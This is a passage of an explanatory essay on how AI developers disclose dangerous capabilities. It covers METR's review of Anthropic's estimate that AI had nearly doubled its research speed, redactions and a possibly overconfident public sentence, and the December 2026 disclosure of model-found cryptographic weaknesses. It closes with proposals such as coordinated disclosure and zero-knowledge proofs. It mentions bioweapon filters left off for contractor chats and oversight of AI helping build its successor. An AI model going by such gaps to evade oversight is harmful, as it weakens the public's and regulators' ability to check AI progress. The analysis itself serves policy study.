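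Anthropic also argued that AI couldn't yet replace its researchers. It tested models on problems its staff had already solved, leaving out those that Claude Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. Model 2, an unreleased model, found the cause of 62.8% of the rest. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. But AI can double the speed of research long before it can replace the researchers. METR had criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking this, and in August the company addressed both whether AI could replace its researchers and whether it had doubled their speed.

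Most of the early coverage focused on other topics. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with Model 2 and Anthropic's decision to raise one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low", although it also mentioned signs that AI was speeding up research. Benzinga reported that AI had significantly sped up Anthropic's research but had not yet doubled its speed.

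### What the private version added

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the fullest account of the private wording. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

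Suppose a research project would take 200 days without AI. If AI speeds it up by a factor of 2, it takes 100 days, and if the factor is 1.97, it takes between 101 and 102. Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to distinguish the two. But a reader who took "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean about 1.5 would expect the project to take about 133 days.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is supposed to give a warning before the risk becomes high. METR's view of the threshold was closer to Anthropic's private view than to its public statement, since both METR and Anthropic,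 in private, called it plausible that the speed-up had passed 2.

Other evidence from that summer supported caution. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The results were consistent with a roughly on-trend improvement, and METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. However, the tasks were too few and too easy to show the upper limit of the model's ability. They also tested what the model could do alone, whereas the threshold concerns how much AI speeds up a whole company's work.

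### How METR measured the pace of progress

METR's separate study of acceleration began on August 12, two days before the risk report came out, and ran until October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the study, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

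The main measurement used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Its main estimate was that they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date. For example, an increase from 10 points a year to 19 points a year would give that ratio.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
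| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. The index also depends on an assumed distribution of task difficulty. When METR varied that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work.

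Even this uncertain estimate relied on information outsiders lacked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could reasonably conclude that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of unreleased models made a lasting change in pace look more likely.

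METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called that figure substantially uncertain. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls also measure something different from the overall acceleration, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for the result.

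The 80% figure matters because Anthropic's threshold counts only the acceleration that automation causes. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the earlier rate, which is below the threshold. But METR's earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI may already have been helping. Suppose it had raised the pace by 15% during that period. Measured from the pace before AI helped, the speed-up due to AI would then be about 2.07, which is above the threshold. Small differences in the baseline therefore decide whether Anthropic exceeded the threshold, even when everyone accepts METR's central figures. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the study and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already exceeded it.

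### Why Anthropic redacted the evidence

Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the key evidence, saying it could help rivals. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions on X. According to Brinsa, he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and added, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

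This defence is stronger than the usual case for a quiet announcement. Anthropic allowed METR to publish that its research had sped up, but withheld details of how. Rivals could copy a training method or an efficient way of using AI in research, but knowing the size of the speed-up doesn't show them how to achieve it. The company also had an obvious commercial reason to keep such details secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction served safety.

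METR recorded the rationale without endorsing it. The redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", and METR noted that it couldn't describe some of them clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. The redacted material included an analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. METR reported finding no clear bottleneck, which is one of its most alarming conclusions, and without that analysis it is also one of the hardest for others to check.

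Publishing the evidence might not have settled the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. But other experts might have noticed an interpretation that METR missed, or shown that one of the two readings of a graph was wrong.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered a different part of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. This fits its claim that it was protecting information about acceleration rather than avoiding criticism. The support is modest, though, because these reviewers worked only from the internal risk report, while the team that reviewed acceleration had seen raw internal data that Anthropic had more reason to protect.

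### Unusually open, or open too late?

Supporters can point to how much Anthropic disclosed without having to. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the company's risk reports, praised the August one for revealing a lot of new information, "some of it rather alarming". For example, Anthropic admitted that the filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. The Next Web drew on that section of the report for its article *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company that cared only about its image would have had good reason to leave the section out.

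Mowshowitz also credited Anthropic with allowing the acceleration study. The company gave METR test scores for internal models, measurements of its training progress, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions, but accepted them if the study could not have happened without them.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and it urged the company to report indicators that would reveal acceleration sooner. The private August report contained at least one such indicator, the one from which METR calculated 1.97. Anthropic seems to have improved the evidence it gave its reviewer, but the public didn't see that figure until November.

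Brinsa mainly criticizes this delay. If a model helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure. Twelve weeks passed between the August report and METR's review. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made about as much progress in that time as it would once have made in 24 weeks, while the public had only the statement "not yet by a factor of 2".

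Anthropic can deserve credit for allowing METR's review and still have given the public a poor summary of what it knew. Brinsa could compare the two versions only because Anthropic had shown METR the private one, so the openness was still useful. A developer that refused outside review would have avoided this comparison, and critics who treat Anthropic more harshly than such a developer give others a reason to refuse.

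### The threshold statement of November 10

Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the registration statement for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold. Securities law imposes liability for misstating material facts in such filings. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change in wording from an earlier amendment, in which Anthropic had said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the new amendment, Anthropic based its conclusion that it had met the threshold on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

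Anthropic's technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, was dated the day before. In it, Anthropic said it didn't consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The technical report also included the kind of doubt that the August sentence lacked.

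The November statement raises a question about how Anthropic applied its threshold in the summer. Its best estimate for the models it had in July was already just below 2. If it had counted expected progress then, as it did in November, it would have been hard to justify saying only that it hadn't reached 2. This doesn't prove that the August statement was wrong, because by November Anthropic had three more months of progress to consider and was relying partly on models it hadn't built yet.

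### Belief, statement and intent

A developer understates a capability if it believes the capability is at one level, says or implies that it is lower, and intends people to believe the lower level. Anthropic's belief is well documented. It can be argued that the company said or implied a lower level, but the case that it intended people to believe the lower level is weak.

The private report shows that Anthropic thought its central estimate, which was already below 2, was more likely too high than too low. It must therefore have thought the chance of having passed 2 was less than even. The public sentence matched what Anthropic considered most likely, so it wasn't a lie. But "plausible" suggests that the chance wasn't tiny. If Anthropic put it at 40%, for example, it told the public without qualification something it thought had a 40% chance of being false. Marsili's idea that insincerity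 comes in degrees applies here, because Anthropic was sincere about which side of 2 it was probably on but less than sincere about how sure it was.

Whether the sentence implied too low a speed-up depends on the reader. Someone who knew that Anthropic's policy set a threshold at 2 would take the sentence as an answer to whether the company had crossed it. Cummins and colleagues found, with other numbers, that people read less into a figure when the conversation has already made it relevant. The word "yet" also suggests that the speed-up was getting close to 2. But a reader who didn't know about the threshold could easily imagine a speed-up of something like 1.5.

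Anthropic's later publications would have supported that guess. According to Mowshowitz, its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's study, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and its report on a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. These figures may not measure the same thing as the private estimate. Still, someone who followed everything Anthropic published would probably have believed the number was lower than the one in the private report.

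The sentence was more misleading about how certain Anthropic was. It told readers that Anthropic hadn't crossed its early warning line, while the company thought it might have. British officials made a similar mistake with BSE when they repeated Southwood's judgement that the risk to people was remote but dropped the warning that came with it. An early warning is useful only if people hear it while there is still doubt, so leaving out the doubt mattered more than the difference between 1.97 and 2.

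The omission would matter less if Anthropic had visibly redacted the caveat, because readers would then have known that something was missing. Brinsa's comparison of the two versions doesn't say whether it did. The omission is hard to justify as a way to avoid helping rivals, because "Our best estimate is just below 2, and it may be higher" contains no method they could copy. At most, it might have persuaded a rival that automating research was worthwhile, which Anthropic's rivals could already see from their own use of AI.

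Nothing in the published record shows that Anthropic wanted readers to underestimate the speed-up. The reason it gave for the November redactions doesn't explain why it chose its words in August. It had a possible motive, because admitting that it might have crossed the threshold would have drawn attention to its unfinished safety measures. But several facts suggest that it wasn't trying to mislead readers. It gave the private wording to an evaluator that had the right to disclose any redactions. The wording seems to have become public through METR's review, from which Anthropic could have removed it. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as a leading concern and called on the industry to slow down, which he would hardly have done if the company were trying to hide the acceleration.

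On this evidence, the August sentence was misleadingly confident, but nobody has shown that it was an understatement in the full sense. The authors might have shortened a complicated estimate into a sentence that was probably true. The third condition would be met if drafts or internal messages showed that someone removed the caveat to make rivals or regulators think AI was helping less than it was.

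## Telling governments and evaluators but not rivals

A developer with a confidential channel can warn the people who need to prepare, without alerting its competitors, so it has less excuse for publishing a false score. In Ding's model, such a channel also made the rival far less likely to speed up after a public warning. But a confidential channel works only if a small number of people can deal with the danger. In December 2026, when two developers reported weaknesses in cryptography that much of the internet relies on, almost everyone had something to fix.

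### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

In June 2024 a group of researchers proposed a process they called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. They meant capabilities that pose a serious risk to public safety or security, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, though many also have defensive uses. The process has four steps:

1. A finder, usually the developer but sometimes an outside researcher, obtains evidence that a model has such a capability.
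2. The finder sends the evidence to a coordinator, an office in the US government that Congress would choose. The law would require some reports, and others would be voluntary.
3. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to a working group of government agencies. Each group has a lead agency, chosen in advance.
4. These agencies and other defenders analyse the danger and respond, ideally before the public hears about it. Defenders can include other AI companies, the firms that rent out computing power, and businesses in the threatened industry.

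Sorting the reports is difficult because nobody has defined a dual-use capability precisely. Companies may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator if they fear being punished for silence, or report too little if they aren't sure the law protects them. The researchers therefore wanted a standard vocabulary for reports, modelled on one that security teams use to decide how urgently to address a software flaw.

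Suppose the hypothetical developer's model scores 82% on the hacking test before release. The developer sends the coordinator the score, some sample attacks and the test conditions. The coordinator judges the report urgent and alerts the cybersecurity group, which contacts the companies that run the exposed systems. The developer then uses the model to find flaws in those systems so the companies can fix them. The researchers give a similar example, in which officials and developers use a model's hacking skill to protect critical infrastructure.

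President Trump revoked the order that required some developers to share test results, so a federal version of the process would have to rely on developers who volunteer until Congress acts.

### How a capability differs from a software flaw

The researchers based their process loosely on how security experts handle software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a deadline, often 90 days. The finder publishes the details once the maker has released a fix or the deadline has passed. Without a deadline, the maker could leave its customers exposed for years without their knowledge.

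A software flaw can usually be fixed by one maker, who can send out the fix without explaining it. But a model that is good at hacking threatens thousands of organisations, and fixing one flaw doesn't stop the model from finding another. News of the capability also stays useful to competitors, because a rival can still learn from a 90-day-old report that the capability is achievable, whereas the details of a software flaw are of little use to an attacker once everyone has installed the fix.

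Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption are especially hard to fix in secret. Better algorithms may already exist, but every bank, browser maker and government office has to switch, and it is difficult to persuade them to hurry without saying why.

### The cryptography warning

On December 2, 2026, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the US civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

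The same day, the NSA, on its own, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). It told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. The two messages can both be true, though the agencies didn't explain how. A spy agency can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, so a threat that isn't immediate for bank customers may already matter for military secrets.

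Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was the first outside body to confirm the discovery, on December 3. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

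Two days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. Both companies had moved up their switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

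The labs' private account may have been more alarming. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report to that effect. If the report is right, "no immediate threat" could still be accurate, because the labs might not yet have had enough computing power for an attack. They were also open about withholding methods and dates, which makes this withholding rather than understatement. But they didn't mention that they were also withholding an estimate of how close they were to a working attack, which a bank would badly want to know.

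### What people could do with the news

Ordinary users could do little except install updates. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people using reputable services and devices with automatic updates would get it without doing anything. Companies could start replacing old encryption sooner. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts advised doing so quickly, although they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

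Companies couldn't tell what to replace first. Suppose a hospital has 400 systems to convert, 100 of which use the affected algorithm, and can convert 50 a month. If it knows which algorithm is affected, it can protect all 100 in two months. If it doesn't know and converts systems in random order, some will almost certainly still be exposed in the eighth month. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) feared that panic would lead to rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can take important systems offline.

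Investors also had to guess, because nobody had said whether the warning affected elliptic-curve cryptography, which Bitcoin relies on and which is one of the two main kinds used on the web. On December 3 Bitcoin's price fell by about 13%, to as low as $50,926, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). An analyst quoted there attributed much of the selling to the NSA's warning. By December 5 the price was about $43,300. The companies' statement, which offered reassurance without details, evidently didn't persuade traders for long. The price rose to nearly $44,700 after it but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, as The Rupture Brief reported.

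On November 30 Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the kind of mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged it no danger to encryption in use. The announcement had added to the confusion because many people mixed it up with the secret discoveries, which were unrelated. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the coordinated statements of December 5 as an attempt to avoid another chaotic round of warnings.

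### What rivals could learn

Secrecy kept the method from rivals, but they still learned that AI could find weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Anthropic and OpenAI had made their discoveries separately, which was stronger evidence than a single discovery that another lab could do the same. But they announced the results together and gave no dates, so they did not tell competitors which of them had been first or how long ago.

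Outsiders also began to work out where the weakness was. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA had published guidance telling operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms it singled out that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, wrote that a reliable source had said a standard curve called P-256 was broken, though cryptographers use "broken" even for attacks that are far from practical. Soghoian had collected both guesses by December 4.

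If they are right, the main secret lasted about two days after the government's announcement, but if they are wrong, people may be replacing the wrong systems. Like the Soviet readers who compared two versions of Smyth's history, Valsorda looked for a secret in instructions that officials had to publish for other reasons. Such instructions are hard to write without hinting at what is wrong with the things people are told to remove.

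### Can developers rely on governments?

Governments have their own interests. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so a new weakness is useful to it for as long as other countries don't know about it. Soghoian points out that only people with access to secret information can say whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses. In 2014, after the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious bug in encryption software, Bloomberg cited two anonymous sources who said the NSA had known about the bug and used it for at least two years. The NSA denied this. The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal flaws it finds, but Soghoian considers the process biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

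In December the NSA did warn people, which counts against the most cynical view. But two companies already knew the secret and wanted to protect their own systems, so the agency couldn't have been confident of keeping it. A developer can reduce this risk by also reporting to a civilian agency and keeping the right to warn the public if officials do nothing.

A government may also read a developer's report as evidence of where its country stands in the AI race. The three agencies opened their statement by praising American leadership in technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said cooperation with the companies was essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security". Officials who hear that an American lab is ahead might urge it to go faster, and if it is behind they might help it catch up. Developers can limit this danger by reporting what defenders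 need, such as the systems at risk and how soon someone could attack them, and by leaving out how they trained the model.

Some officials won't be able to judge what they receive. Cryptography is an unusually easy case, since the NSA employs many mathematicians and the NCSC could confirm within a day of the announcement that the discovery was valid. Few agencies are as well equipped to judge whether AI has doubled the speed of a company's research. Even in December, NIST, which sets America's civilian cryptography standards, issued only a short statement that named no algorithms. Evaluators such as METR can supply some of the missing expertise.

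But evaluators and outside experts usually need a developer's permission to see anything. METR's study of Anthropic depended on information the company was free to withhold. According to Soghoian, the cryptographers who knew about the December discoveries had been sworn to secrecy and risked losing access to the most important event of their careers if they spoke publicly. People in that position may soften their criticism without being asked. A legal right of access would help, as would requiring evaluators to publish the requests a developer turned down.

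Foreign governments may hear little or nothing. Britain learned of the discovery through an intelligence partnership, but European Union countries worried that they weren't getting full information from the United States, according to Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Politico report. The summary said European officials had to calm the public without much reliable information. A French hospital may use the same algorithms as a British one, so this difference wasn't based on need. Wider sharing would be fairer, but each additional government would increase the risk of a leak.

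The public can't check whether private disclosure is working. Constantin reported that Axios compared the NSA's oversight of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". If officials ignore a warning, or use it to favour one company, voters may never find out.

### Publishing later

Setting a publication date in advance would answer part of this objection. Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date for releasing what they had withheld. They could promise to publish the dates of discovery and the computing power needed for an attack, either when most important systems have switched or by a fixed deadline, whichever comes first. Officials and companies would then know that others would eventually judge how they had used the time.

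How long to delay publishing an attack should depend on who it would expose. In July 2026 Anthropic published two other attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described both openly because neither affected any system in use.

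Publishing a model's test scores a few months late could hide the size of a developer's current lead while still leaving an honest record. But if AI is advancing quickly, the developer may have already replaced the model by the time the public sees its scores six months later. Delay is therefore better suited to methods and exact scores than to warnings.

### Combined figures and marked redactions

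Developers can also give their figures to an evaluator, which publishes a single figure for the group. Suppose four developers' best unreleased models score 82%, 74%, 61% and 55% on a hacking test. The evaluator could publish the average, 68%, or report that the best model scored 82% without naming its developer. The highest score is more useful to a bank, which has to prepare for the most dangerous model. But the other three developers would also learn that one of their rivals had reached 82%.

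A published average hides individual scores only if several developers contribute. If two developers average 70%, the one that scored 58% can work out that the other scored 82%. With four, it can work out only the total of the other three scores. A developer could still lower the average by submitting a weak test, so the evaluator would need to run the tests or check them.

When an evaluator publishes a report on a single developer, it can mark what the developer removed and say whether the removed material matters. Readers learn very little from "Figure removed" alone, but a note such as "Figure removed; it makes us more concerned than the rest of this report suggests" shows them which way to adjust their view without giving rivals a method. METR did something like this in its study of Anthropic. The December statements included no such note. The NCSC called the discovery valid, but neither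 it nor the American agencies said how much worse the withheld details would make the threat look to a reasonable reader.

### Proving a result without revealing the method

Readers of a redacted report still have to trust whoever read the original. Cryptography can sometimes remove that need by letting a developer prove it has a result without showing how it got it.

The easiest way for a developer to prove it has a capability is to accept a challenge. In elliptic-curve cryptography, each user has a secret number and publishes a public key calculated from it. Calculating the key from the number is easy, but working backwards should be practically impossible. To test a developer that claims to have an attack, cryptographers could generate a new public key from the next day's newspaper headlines, so that nobody knows the secret number. If the developer then produces that number, it must have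 a working attack.

This works only for attacks that someone has enough computing power to run. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) makes a similar distinction about the July discoveries. Anyone could check the attack on HAWK by running the code, which recovered the keys for a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours. The AES attack was a subtler speed-up and much harder to check. If the December attacks need more computing power than the labs have, the labs can't meet a full-size challenge, though they might break a shorter key that no one else has broken.

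A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. For example, you might have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend shows you one in each hand, puts them behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You then say whether they swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and you would be right half the time. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers would convince your friend that the balls differ without revealing which one is red.

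Mathematicians have extended the idea to computer programs and formal proofs. In principle, a developer could prove that it has a program that breaks a certain cipher within a stated number of steps, or a computer-checked proof that such an attack exists, without showing either. Experts would still need to check that the published claim means what it appears to mean. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* raises this problem about computer-checked proofs in general. Many attacks also rely on unproven assumptions, so a developer can't formally prove that those attacks work.

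These proofs help most against hype. They would have answered people who suspected in December that the companies were exaggerating, but they would also have given rivals undeniable evidence that the capabilities were achievable.

Proofs of a model's test score do little to expose understatement. A developer could prove that its model solves at least 60% of a test, but that proof would be just as valid if the model could solve 82%. Ruling out a higher score takes thorough elicitation, which requires access to the model.
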